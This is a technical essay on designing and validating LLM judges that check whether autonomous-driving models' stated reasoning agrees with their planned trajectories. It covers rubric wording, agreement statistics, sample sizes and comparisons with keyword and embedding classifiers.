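Each part gets 2 if the motion carries out the claim, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if the motion contradicts the claim. The judge can also give two answers without a number, "not claimed" if the text makes no claim on the point and "cannot tell" if the supplied motion can't settle the claim. These two answers should stay separate because many "not claimed" answers point to vague text, while many "cannot tell" answers mean the judge needs more evidence, such as a longer trajectory or the position of the stop line.

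The stated reason stays out of the rubric, since grading it takes a separate question and the camera images.

Now take the pedestrian example, in which the text says "slow down and stop for the pedestrian" and the car goes straight while slowing from 8.0 to 5.6 m/s in five seconds. Two careful raters could fill in the rubric like this:

| Part | Claim in the text | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
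| Direction of speed | Slow down | 2 | 2 |
| Size | Come to a stop | 0 | Cannot tell |
| Timing | Stop before the pedestrian | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Sideways movement | None | Not claimed | Not claimed |

Rater A reads "stop" as a claim about the five seconds in the table. The car has lost less than a third of its speed, so it hasn't stopped. Rater B reads "stop" as a plan that may finish later. If the final score is the average of the numbers, rater A gives 1 out of 2 and rater B gives 2 out of 2 for the same text and drive. A third rater could justify a 1 for size, since the car has begun to stop.

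The prompt from Foutter and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. The speed falls throughout, which favours "consistent". But the prompt describes the expected waypoint pattern as "spacing collapse", and here the distance covered per second only shrinks from 7.8 to 5.8 m, which may not count as a collapse.

The raters disagree about what the word "stop" requires the car to do, so more effort from them won't remove the disagreement. The rubric has to define this in a sentence. One workable rule sets a limit of, say, 2 m/s² on the braking still needed after the trajectory ends. Up to that limit, the answer for size is "cannot tell", with a note that the stop isn't due yet. If the car needs to brake harder than that, or has already passed the stopping point, the answer is 0. If nobody supplied the stopping point, the answer is "cannot tell". With the stopping point 45 m ahead, the stop isn't due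 yet, but at 40 m the car needs 2.6 m/s² and the answer is 0. A limit of 3 m/s² would reverse the result at 40 m, so the rubric should state the limit rather than leave it to each rater.

### Choosing the solved examples

Solved examples show the judge where the boundaries lie, so obvious cases waste the space. A car that speeds up after writing "stop" teaches very little. These invented cases would do more:

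| Text | Motion | Answer | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down and stop" | 8.0 to 7.9 m/s, stop line already behind the car | Stop contradicted | A trace of slowing isn't enough |
| "There is no need to stop" | Steady 8 m/s | Consistent | Negation |
| "Nudge right past the barricades on the left" | Shifts left within the lane | Contradicted | Which direction is the intent |
| "Ease off until the gap opens" | 12 to 10 m/s, then steady | Consistent | Unusual wording |
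| "Proceed with care" | Steady 8 m/s | Not claimed | Vague text |

The set covers both kinds of error. A lenient judge would pass the first case because the speed does fall a little, and a judge that reacts to keywords would fail the second because it contains "stop". Examples of only one kind could push the judge towards the other error.

Near misses are rare in ordinary data, but a builder can make them. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini insert single contradictions into driving records to train a smaller judge. They ask Gemini for the smallest change that breaks one link, and they want the text to stay fluent and the contradiction to take some understanding to catch. They recommend swapping a manoeuvre for a similar one. When Gemini rewrites a justification, it must argue for the new manoeuvre as if the old one had never existed, avoiding phrases such as "rather than" that would reveal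 the edit. A person should still check each result before it goes into a judge's prompt, because the edits sometimes fail to create a contradiction.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the reverse shortage in *NextMe-800*. They were testing ways to score predictions of what a person would do next, and few real predictions were close to the truth. So they added rewrites of the true action, some that kept the meaning and some that changed the verb or the object. Driving data has plenty of cases where the reasoning matches the motion, but a builder may still need paraphrases to cover unusual wordings of a correct intent.

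None of the examples should come from the test set. For driving data, they should also come from drives that aren't in the test set, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. When Chen and colleagues' driving model retrieved past cases to help it answer, a query could pull in roughly forty adjacent frames from its own scene, so they blocked every entry from that scene. The rubric's wording can also leak information about the test set if it is revised on test scenes. For the hazard test, Foutter and colleagues revised their prompt on separate images scored by people, then left it unchanged for the 66 test scenes.

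The number and order of examples are mostly guesswork for driving judges, as the evidence comes from other tasks. In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the two answers were swapped in 65% of comparisons without solved examples and 77.5% with them. They warned that a more consistent verdict isn't necessarily more accurate, and the longer prompts cost about four times as much. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were common among its examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. Changing only the order of the examples could change its accuracy substantially.

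GPT-3 is an old model, and current ones may well be steadier, but this is easy to check. A builder can run fifty labelled pairs with the examples in two or three orders, then with a different mix of labels, and count how many verdicts change. Most real driving pairs are consistent, so randomly drawn examples would be mostly consistent too. If the old bias persists, those examples would make the judge too lenient.

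### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict is easier to define and check. *Alpamayo-R1* uses such verdicts to evaluate its dataset, though its training rubric is graded. GPT-5 answers true-or-false questions about the driving decision, the presence of causal factors, and whether the cause explains the decision. NVIDIA chose this format to limit the evaluator's hallucinations, and reports 92% alignment with human evaluation on the same data. That is encouraging, but without a graded version scored on the same samples, it doesn't show that the true-or-false format caused the agreement.

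All-or-nothing scoring also ignores partial success. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) describe an agent that has to list five reviews and finds four. Pass-or-fail scoring gives it the same result as an agent that found none. They instead split each run into steps, written as sentences, and have a language model decide whether an agent's step means the same as a person's. A stated intent with several stages can be split in the same way. "Slow down, let the pedestrian cross, then carry on" becomes three yes-or-no questions, and the share of yes answers is a graded score with a clear meaning.

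A graded scale is only useful if the middle grades carry information. Meng and colleagues measured how far scores spread by sorting them into ten equal bins and computing

$$H_{10} = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. The value is 0 if every score falls in one bin and 1 if the bins fill evenly. Four LLM judges came out between 0.89 and 0.96. A reranker, which is a model trained to rate how well two texts match, ranked predictions in the order people preferred more often than any of those judges did, yet it put about 70% of its scores at the two ends of the scale and reached only 0.64. Good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee usable middle grades. A wide spread isn't always a virtue either. Meng and colleagues built their test set to cover the whole range, whereas on driving data, where most pairs agree, a sound judge should give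 mostly high scores.

The hazard test shows that a graded scale can end up binary. Foutter and colleagues count only a score of 2 as success, because a 1 often meant vague reasoning or a change of path that they couldn't confidently attribute to the hazard. The middle grade was still useful because it kept doubtful cases out of the top grade.

It is also possible to get a graded number from a binary verdict. The smaller judge that the group trained produces either CONSISTENT or INCONSISTENT, and they read off the strength of each option before the model commits to one:

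$$P(\text{consistent}) = \frac{e^{l^+}}{e^{l^+} + e^{l^-}}$$

Here $l^+$ and $l^-$ are the raw scores that the model assigns to the two words. The same method works on a scale of digits. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.45, 4 a probability of 0.40 and 5 a probability of 0.15, the most likely digit is 3 but the probability-weighted average is 3.7. The average preserves more of the judge's uncertainty, but it treats the steps between grades as equal, and nothing in the Alpamayo rubric supports that assumption. Some commercial models don't expose these probabilities.

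### Reasons, quotations and structure

A language model writes from left to right, so a score can't draw on a rationale written after it. In the hazard test, the judge works through the steps before it scores. The consistency prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, and the DriveLMM-o1 prompt forbids explanations.

The best evidence for having the judge reason before it gives a verdict comes from maths. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 pairs of maths answers with a plain prompt, and 6 of 20 when prompted to solve the problem itself first. Comparing a sentence with a speed profile also takes several steps, so asking for reasoning before the verdict is a sensible default. The order probably matters less for models that reason internally before they write anything.

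The consistency prompt requires an explanation only when the verdict is INCONSISTENT. This shortens the output, but a reviewer has no explanation to check when a "consistent" verdict is wrong. Anyone who plans to use the explanations to find errors should request them for both verdicts, at least on a sample.

Requiring the judge to quote its input makes its rationale easier to check. The judge copies the words that state the intent and the numbers that support its verdict, and code confirms that both occur in the input. Foutter and colleagues ask for "geometric evidence" whenever a trajectory fails, though they don't measure whether this improves the verdicts. An accurate quotation can still mislead if, for example, the judge copies "slow down" from "slow down after the junction" and so omits the timing.

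For the pedestrian example, rater B's answer could look like this:

```json
{
  "intent_quote": "slow down and stop",
  "motion_evidence": "8.0 m/s at 0 s, 5.6 m/s at 5 s",
  "reason": "Speed falls throughout; stopping point not given.",
  "speed_direction": "2",
  "size": "cannot tell",
  "timing": "cannot tell",
  "sideways": "not claimed"
}
```

The format is JSON, which code can read directly. Many model providers can force an answer to fit a fixed set of fields, and the DriveLMM-o1 script uses this to keep incomplete answers out of the results. Mix-ups are still possible. In that script, one criterion is named "Commonsense Reasoning" in the prompt but "Commonsense" in the enforced format.

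The example deliberately omits an overall score. The DriveLMM-o1 prompt asks the judge to average its own twelve scores, but Chen and colleagues found that the reported average sometimes did not match those scores, so they calculated it themselves. Foutter and colleagues tell their judge to combine the verdicts "mechanically" and not to reconsider the whole, but a line of code would do that without relying on the judge to follow the instruction.

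### Temperature and repeated votes

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, and Chen and colleagues run their judge, GPT-4o-mini, at that setting. This reduces variation but doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the scores. The judge runs on a provider's servers and accepts no random seed, so they treat the saved outputs as the record of the evaluation. A provider can also change a model without changing its name, so it is safer to keep every raw answer with the date and the exact prompt.

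A single run doesn't show how much the verdicts would vary. Foutter and colleagues average trajectory error over three trials but have Gemini judge consistency only on the first. Small differences between their consistency scores could therefore come partly from the judge or from the choice of trial.

Asking several times and taking the majority helps when mistakes are independent. If each vote is wrong with probability $e$, the majority of three is wrong with probability

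$$3e^2 - 2e^3$$

If three answers err independently, taking the majority cuts a 20% error rate to about 10%. But repeated answers from one model tend to share mistakes. If the model reverses left and right in the coordinate system, it will misread a lane change every time, and voting won't correct the error. Different models are more likely to make different errors, which is a reason to prefer the mixed panel that Nguyen and colleagues use for labelling intents. All three models can still misread the same ambiguous phrase, though.

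An odd number of voters avoids most ties on a yes-or-no question. When Foutter and colleagues had four people label 100 traces, the vote tied on 5 to 10 of them, depending on the link, and they excluded those traces when comparing Gemini with the majority. With a "cannot tell" option, even three voters can give three different answers, so the prompt's author has to decide in advance how to handle that. Sending such cases to a person is usually better than forcing a verdict, because the rubric is often missing a sentence that would settle them.

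## How well judges agree with human raters

Language models that only read the text agree most with people. Nguyen and colleagues had one person label 200 reasoning traces and compared those labels with the majority vote of their three models. Cohen's kappa was 0.949 for the stated action, 0.968 for hallucination (whether the trace mentions something that isn't there), 0.969 for whether the trace mentions the relevant road user, and 1.000 for the colour of a traffic light. With four possible labels for the action, a kappa of 0.949 means roughly four to eight disagreements in 200, depending on how common each label was.

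These four kappas validate only the reading of the text. Fixed rules then compare that reading with the motion, and the kappas would stay the same even if those rules were too lenient. To validate the whole pipeline, people would have to look at the text and the motion together and judge for themselves whether the two match.

The reading task was also easier than it would be on a real road. Each simulated scene contained one critical road user or road feature, and the prompt told the models what it was and where it was. Recorded drives include many road users, often without a list identifying them. Because only one annotator labeled the scenes, we also can't tell how often a second would have chosen different labels.

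### Judging whether the driving is reasonable

Much larger sets of human labels exist for the related question of whether a car drove well. They contain no reasoning traces, and a car can drive badly while following its stated reasoning exactly, so they bear on consistency only indirectly. They are still relevant because a judge of driving quality has to read motion from pictures, as does a joint judge that sees plots of the path.

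In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored recorded human driving with EPDMS, a standard set of rules covering collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and picked out segments that scored badly. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in context and gave a short justification. This produced 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of them failures. The test set has 1,083 windows, 23.3% of them failures.

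The table gives accuracy when a score above 0.7 counts as "reasonable", and the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS rules | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 65.7 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 76.7 | 48.6 |
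| Classifier trained on image features | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 80.9 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.4's scores carried almost no information about which test windows were failures (AUC 48.6). Its accuracy was much higher than that of the rules, but a judge that approved every window would have been just as accurate, because 76.7% of the windows are reasonable.

DriveJudge is a fine-tuned vision-language model that uses camera frames and an overhead plot to select which of seven rules apply in the scene. If a car crosses a lane line to get past a construction zone, for example, the model can set aside the lane-keeping rule. Code, rather than the model, computes the rule scores and combines those for the rules the model kept.

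Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of direct scoring to weak spatial precision. In one of their examples, the direct scorer misses that a car leaves its lane during a left turn. A test with a smaller model supports this explanation. Fine-tuning it to score directly raised the AUC from 50.1 to 68.7, while fine-tuning it to choose rules gave an AUC of 78.0. The rules use the coordinates of lanes and vehicles, whereas the direct scorer has to estimate distances from a picture. Some of the gap may therefore come from the form of the input. A direct scorer that received the distances as numbers might do better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

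With only a prompt and no training, the model that chose which rules to apply reached 56.1, slightly below the 57.7 that EPDMS gets by applying every rule everywhere. The 56.1 is the relevant figure for anyone planning to rely on a prompted judge, though a larger model might choose rules better.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked for a preference between two paths instead of a score. Each of its 5,730 pairs compares a human driver's path with an alternative that scores differently on lane keeping or progress. The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those that seemed too ambiguous. EPDMS agreed with the labels on 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance partly because the group had sought out scenes that EPDMS tends to misjudge. GPT-5 reached 55.2% and OpenAI's o3 reached 53.3%. The group's fine-tuned model, also called DriveCritic, reached 76.0%.

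That result should be compared with a baseline the paper doesn't include, a judge that recognises human driving and always chooses it. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2%), so such a judge would beat DriveCritic without weighing up the two paths. The training data may even encourage this, since 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs carry the label "human path preferred". Recognising the human path takes some skill, because the model isn't told which one it is, but the test is supposed to measure a different skill.

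Song and colleagues also swapped the order of the two paths. Accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 76.5%, but 18% of the verdicts did. With only two options, each changed verdict went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and there were almost as many of one as of the other. A judge's accuracy can therefore stay steady even when its verdicts are often inconsistent.

Song and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the training pairs that differ only in progress. With instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline, it matched 82% of the verified test labels. This is more encouraging than the 55.2%, but that figure comes from a more general prompt and covers both kinds of pair, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a written guideline can help a prompted judge a lot, at least in reproducing the judgement of the person who wrote it.

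It is less clear whether other people share that judgement. When Sun and colleagues reused the test set, they removed 304 pairs, about a quarter, because they saw no clear preference. In a typical case, one path creeps forward and the other stays put, and both are safe. Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found ambiguous, so one expert had considered all 304 clear.

On the 862 pairs left after the doubtful ones were removed, DriveJudge scored 82.8% and DriveCritic 76.3%. Both beat the missing baseline, since a metric that measures distance from the human path, and so should always choose that path, scored 70.5%. The two papers report identical scores for GPT-5 and for a supervised classifier, although their test sets differ. Sun and colleagues may have copied these scores from the earlier paper, so the scores are a poor basis for comparison.

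### What percentages and correlations hide

GPT-5.4 matched a judge that approves everything. Two raters who reject almost everything can look just as good. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked language-model agents where certain functions and classes are defined in Python projects. A rule checked whether every name, file path and number in the answer had appeared in something the agent retrieved. An LLM judge separately read the same record and decided whether it supported every claim.

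Over 1,917 records, the rule and the judge agreed 77.6% of the time. The judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%, so they would often have agreed by accident:

$$p_e = 0.064 \times 0.209 + 0.936 \times 0.791 \approx 0.013 + 0.740 = 0.754$$

That leaves about two percentage points of agreement beyond chance, out of a possible 25:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09$$

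Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to the imbalance and conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their own percentages don't fit that reading. If the judge accepted only answers that also passed the rule, the two would agree on 85.5% of the records and kappa would be about 0.41. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
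|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 47 | 76 |
| Judge rejects | 354 | 1,440 |

The judge accepted 123 answers, 76 of which had failed the rule. The 77.6% agreement looks high because both raters reject most answers, but that doesn't explain why they disagree about most of the answers that either one accepts. One known cause is that refusals pass the rule automatically, because they contain no names to check. Neither rater is a person, so the experiment can't show which is right more often. Someone would have to read the 430 disagreements to find out.

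NVIDIA reports that its true-or-false checks on Alpamayo-R1's data agree with people 92% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people answered "true". It would be a strong result if they answered "true" to half of the questions, but a weak one if they did so for 90%, because a judge that always answered "true" would then agree with them 90% of the time.

Graded scores can also correlate well with reference scores while agreeing poorly with them. Towards Data Science's *DiffuJudge-AV* is a single author's report on judges that grade answers to questions about driving videos from 1 to 5. One judge, a Claude model that saw only text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.753 with the reference scores but a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.057. It gave about 80% of the answers a 3 and caught only 2% of those with a reference score of 2 or lower.

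An invented example shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose the reference scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge's averages over several runs are 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The correlation is 1, because correlation ignores how widely the scores are spread. Rounded to whole grades, the judge's averages all become 3, so weighted kappa is 0 and the judge would never flag an answer, even though its unrounded averages could be used to rank them.

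When the same Claude model also saw three frames from the video, its correlation fell slightly, to 0.708, while weighted kappa rose to 0.632. With the frames, it caught 94% of the bad answers, but only 45% of the answers it flagged were bad. Choosing between the two set-ups by correlation would favor the one without frames, which missed nearly every bad answer.

The article is more useful as a warning about metrics than as a ranking of judges. Its reference scores come from Lingo-Judge, a trained classifier, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. The runs with video used 100 items, and those without used 200. The article reports a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 1.00 for its best judge, which give an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.60, but its results table lists 0.712.

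### Designing a validation for intent against motion

A random sample shows how the judge performs in ordinary use, but it will consist mostly of easy matches. The builder should add a second sample of hard cases, such as near misses, vague text, gentle bends, manoeuvres with several stages, and stops that aren't due until after the trajectory ends, and should keep the results for the two samples separate. The builder should also keep doubtful pairs and allow "cannot tell" as an answer, because such pairs will also occur in use.

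At least two people, and preferably three, should label every pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale. They should watch the drive, with the path drawn on the video or a map. If they read only the text summary that the judge reads, an error in the summary will mislead both them and the judge, and they will agree on wrong answers.

The write-up gives agreement between the human raters first, because the judge's figure is interpreted against it. If two careful annotators reach a kappa of only 0.6 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.6 with each of them is doing about as well as another annotator. Low agreement between people can also mean that the rubric is unclear, as with the two raters who disagreed about "stop", and then the rubric needs fixing before anyone tests the judge. Some disagreement will probably remain, as in the tied votes among the four people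 who labelled traces for Foutter and colleagues.

With three annotators, the judge's agreement with the majority vote will tend to look better than one annotator's agreement with another, because the vote filters out individual errors. It is fairer to compare the average agreement across all pairs of annotators with the average agreement between the judge and each annotator.

The write-up also needs a separate error rate for each class, because a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on one of them. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, fourteen models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written at high-school level. They recognised correct feedback more than 96% of the time but were poor at catching incorrect feedback.

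For a consistency judge, the two rates to report are the share of real contradictions that it catches and the share of real matches that it wrongly flags. Take an invented judge that catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of matches:

| Contradictions in the sample | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 89% |
| 26% | 87% | 0.68 | 74% |
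| 5% | 90% | 0.39 | 30% |

The judge is the same in every row. As contradictions become rarer, raw agreement rises, but each flag is less likely to be correct. Kappa also falls, so a kappa measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to data where nearly everything matches. The two error rates still apply when the mix changes, provided the contradictions are about equally hard to spot.

### How many pairs to label

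The number of contradictions in the sample limits how precisely anyone can measure the share that the judge catches. Suppose the builder expects about 80% and wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 points. The usual approximation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.10^2} \approx 62$$

The sample therefore needs 62 contradictory pairs, in addition to any matching pairs. At the 26% rate that Yu and colleagues found, a random sample would need about 240 pairs to include that many contradictions. Three annotators labeling every pair would produce 720 labels, which would take 24 hours at two minutes each. If only 5% of pairs are contradictory, the sample grows to about 1,240 pairs. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points roughly quadruples the pairs, labels and hours required.

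Smaller samples give wider confidence intervals. Nguyen and colleagues checked 126 of ORION's answers by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves, with an interval from 9.2% to 21.5%.

When contradictions are rare, a simple rule can pick out suspicious pairs for the annotators, but the results then need weighting. For example, a rule might flag 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the annotators might label 150 flagged pairs and 150 unflagged ones. Suppose the judge caught 80 of the 90 contradictions they found among the flagged pairs and 1 of the 3 among the unflagged pairs. Without weighting, the judge caught 81 of 93 contradictions, or 87%. But each labelled pair represents about 7 pairs in the full set if it was flagged and 60 if it was not, and weighting by those numbers lowers the judge's catch rate to 76%. This estimate has a large uncertainty because it depends heavily on the three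 unflagged contradictions. Labelling more unflagged pairs would reduce that uncertainty.

All of these sums assume independent pairs, and neighbouring frames from one drive aren't independent. If the sample takes $m$ pairs from each drive, and their results have a correlation of $\rho$ within a drive, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If each drive contributes ten contradictory frames with a correlation of 0.5, the number of contradictions needed rises by a factor of 5.5, from 62 to 341. Taking one pair from each drive avoids the extra labelling.

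## Judges compared with keyword, rule and embedding methods

A judge that agrees well with people wastes money if a cheaper method agrees with them equally well. The cheaper methods in driving research are closed-vocabulary checks, which differ mainly in how they extract a label from the text.

### How the simpler methods work

Keyword matching needs the least machinery. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips and searched the 300 traces for words from ten categories of action. Each claimed action then has to meet a condition on the trajectory:

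- A stop needs a final speed below 0.5 m/s.
- A deceleration needs a change in speed beyond a threshold of 1.0.
- A turn needs more than 1 m of sideways movement towards the stated side.

The condition for deceleration is ambiguous because its formula uses a change in speed, but its threshold is in m/s², a unit of acceleration. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car slows from 8.0 to 5.6 m/s in five seconds. This drop of 2.4 m/s would pass a threshold of 1.0 m/s, but the average deceleration of 0.48 m/s² would fail a threshold of 1.0 m/s². The claim to stop fails under either reading.

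The rule match that NVIDIA used to train *Alpamayo-R1* uses a list of driving decisions, seven for speed and eight for sideways movement. It gives a 1 only if the stated reasoning agrees with the motion on both speed and sideways movement. A model that got each of these right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score 1 on only 64% of its outputs.

However, the decisions are broader than keywords. "Yield" covers both slowing and stopping to give way to a pedestrian, so the car in the example could pass the check on speed even though it never stops. It also passes under the rules of Nguyen and colleagues.

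Wagner and colleagues replaced the word list with embeddings for KITScenes LongTail, their dataset of a thousand rare driving scenarios such as road closures, accidents and snow. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Their list has ten actions, five for acceleration (such as "decelerate slightly") and five for steering (such as "steer to the left"), and each has a reference embedding $\mu_c$. The classifier embeds a piece of the reasoning trace as $z$ and picks the action whose reference points in the most similar direction:

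$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos(z,\mu_c), \qquad \cos(z,\mu_c) = \frac{z\cdot\mu_c}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}$$

If "speed up a little" has a similarity of 0.85 to "accelerate slightly", 0.79 to "accelerate strongly" and 0.35 to "decelerate slightly", the classifier picks "accelerate slightly". This is called Rocchio classification. It needs no list of synonyms, because a phrase nobody anticipated will still be closer to some actions than to others.

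Thresholds then label the motion, separately for the first three seconds and the last two. At average speeds up to 60 km/h, an average acceleration within 0.6 m/s² of zero counts as maintaining speed, and a final sideways offset under 0.5 m counts as steering straight. Above 60 km/h the acceleration band widens to 1.2 m/s², so a car at 100 km/h can lose 13 km/h in three seconds and still count as maintaining speed. The car in the pedestrian example brakes at 0.5 m/s² and then at 0.45 m/s². Both values are within the low-speed band, so both phases would count as maintaining speed, which contradicts "slow down".

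The formula always returns an action, even when the text doesn't describe one. "Slow down and stop for the pedestrian" doesn't mention steering, but a classifier that has to choose among five steering labels will still assign one. Wagner and colleagues don't explain how they handle this, or how they divide Alpamayo's single sentence between the two phases.

### The wording test

Wagner and colleagues tested whether their classifier matches an action to a reworded version of it but not to a different action. They compared the classifier with Lingo-Judge, an existing grader for driving questions, and with BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older measures of word overlap. A perfect score is 1.

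| Language | Embedding classifier | Lingo-Judge | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The embedding classifier has the highest overall score and Lingo-Judge the second highest, but both scores have a spread of 0.08, four times the gap between them, so the test doesn't show which is better. The classifier's lead also comes entirely from Chinese. On English and Spanish together, Lingo-Judge is ahead by about 0.01, and its model card lists English as its only language.

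Both clearly beat the word-overlap measures, which is the more useful result. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Lingo-Judge, gives examples that show how word overlap predictably fails. CIDEr, another word-overlap measure, gives a very high score to "The traffic lights are showing red" when the reference has them green, because only one word differs. It gives a score of almost zero to "There are no cars driving in my direction" when the reference is "None".

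The test is easy, though. For each of the ten actions, it uses the original label and about seven close variants, such as "speeding up a little" for "accelerate slightly" or "turn left" for "steer to the left". None of the English phrasings contains a negation, and none in any of the three languages contains a condition, a reason or a second action. Wagner and colleagues also use the same list as a lookup table to parse model outputs, so the test provides little evidence about phrases outside the list, such as "ease off until the gap opens".

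### What Lingo-Judge is

Marcu and colleagues built Lingo-Judge by fine-tuning DeBERTa-V3, a small language model for classifying text, on answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. It takes a question, a human answer and a model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. It can't follow a new rubric or give a reason. Wagner and colleagues describe it differently, as an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters, more than twenty times the size of their 300-million-parameter embedding model. They conclude that their own small classifier outperforms "computationally heavy" LLM judges.

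Wayve's published *Lingo-Judge* weights are a single 738 MB file, which confirms the smaller size. At four bytes per weight, that is about 184 million parameters, fewer than the embedding model has. The figure of 7 billion may come from the baseline vision-language model in the same paper, which uses a language model of that size.

The wording test therefore compares two small text models. It didn't include a general model with a prompt and a rubric, so its result isn't evidence for or against prompted judges.

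In 2023, Marcu and colleagues compared their classifier with GPT-4 on a different task, grading answers to driving questions. The classifier matched human verdicts on 95.0% of answers. GPT-4 matched them on 90.6% when it graded directly and 91.2% when it first worked out how to check the answer.

GPT-4 had two disadvantages compared with Lingo-Judge. Lingo-Judge had been trained on marked answers to the same set of questions, though not on the answers in the test. GPT-4's prompt also called it "compassionate" and told it to show empathy and reward partly correct answers. In one printed example, GPT-4 credits an answer with stating a traffic light's colour accurately when the colour is wrong. A stricter prompt or a current model might have closed part of the gap.

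The classifier is less reliable on unfamiliar writing. It estimated that 56.6% of short GPT-4V answers were correct, almost exactly the human figure of 56.67%. But it estimated that 45.4% of answers from Fuyu, a vision-language model with a different style of answer, were correct, while people found that only 17.69% were. A trained grader that is accurate on one driving model's text may be badly wrong on another's, so its users have to validate it again for each new model.

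### Why the headline rates don't compare

Both driving studies report worryingly low figures. Mayumu and colleagues give Alpamayo-R1 a mean consistency of 0.483. Wagner and colleagues report the share of scenarios with full coherence, which ranges from 3% to 50% across ten models and is 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. Because one figure is a mean score and the other is a share of scenarios, they don't show a decline from one Alpamayo model to the next.

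Much of the difference comes from the counting. Full coherence requires four matches at once, one for acceleration and one for steering in each of the two phases. The average share of matches for Alpamayo 1.5 is 0.61. If the four matches were independent and equally likely, all of them would succeed with probability

$$0.61^4 \approx 0.14$$

which is close to the reported 16%. Compared on average matches, Alpamayo 1.5 looks more consistent than its predecessor (0.61 against 0.483), though the two studies also used different scenes and thresholds.

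The same calculation fits some of the other models much less well:

| Model | Average share of matches | Expected full coherence | Reported full coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.61 | 14% | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 0.56 | 10% | 14% |
| OneVL | 0.77 | 35% | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 0.59 | 12% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.61 | 14% | 30% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 0.67 | 20% | 50% |
| Molmo2-ER | 0.50 | 6% | 3% |

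Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same average, but Haiku's mismatches are concentrated in fewer scenarios, so more of its scenarios have none. Haiku therefore looks almost twice as consistent when the two are compared by full coherence.

Cosmos-Reason2 may have the highest rate partly because of a fallback. When a model outputs no usable trajectory or copies the past one, Wagner and colleagues substitute a straight path at constant speed. They report that Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER often copy. If such a model wrote "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight", the substitute would match all four labels, although the model had planned nothing. If it wrote "decelerate slightly" and "steer straight", the substitute would match exactly half of them, which would fit Molmo2-ER's unusual combination of 0.50 and 3%. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, but leaving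 the substituted trajectories out of the score would show whether it is correct.

Some models' text is also much easier to classify than others'. Wagner and colleagues prompt the general-purpose and embodied models to state their actions in exactly the ten allowed phrases, but the driving models write as they normally do, so the classifier has to interpret their text. When the scoring also considers the classifier's second choice of label, Alpamayo 1.5's score rises from 0.61 to 0.72, which removes more than a quarter of its mismatches. The reduction is about a quarter for all four driving models and ranges from 2% to 14% for the six prompted models. Some of the gain is luck, since two guesses match more often than one. Still, one would expect this pattern if the classifier sometimes misreads free text, so part of the driving models' incoherence may come from the measurement.

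The keyword study has a similar problem with text that its method can't classify. It puts 160 of the 300 outputs (53.3%) in the low-consistency group but counts only 78 mismatches between a stated action and the motion, so at least 82 outputs scored low without a counted mismatch. The reported rates for the four individual actions also suggest this, because all are above the overall mean of 0.483: 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for decelerating, and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging. The most likely explanation is that a trace with no recognised action scored 0. If so, about half of the low-consistency group scored low because of gaps in the word list.

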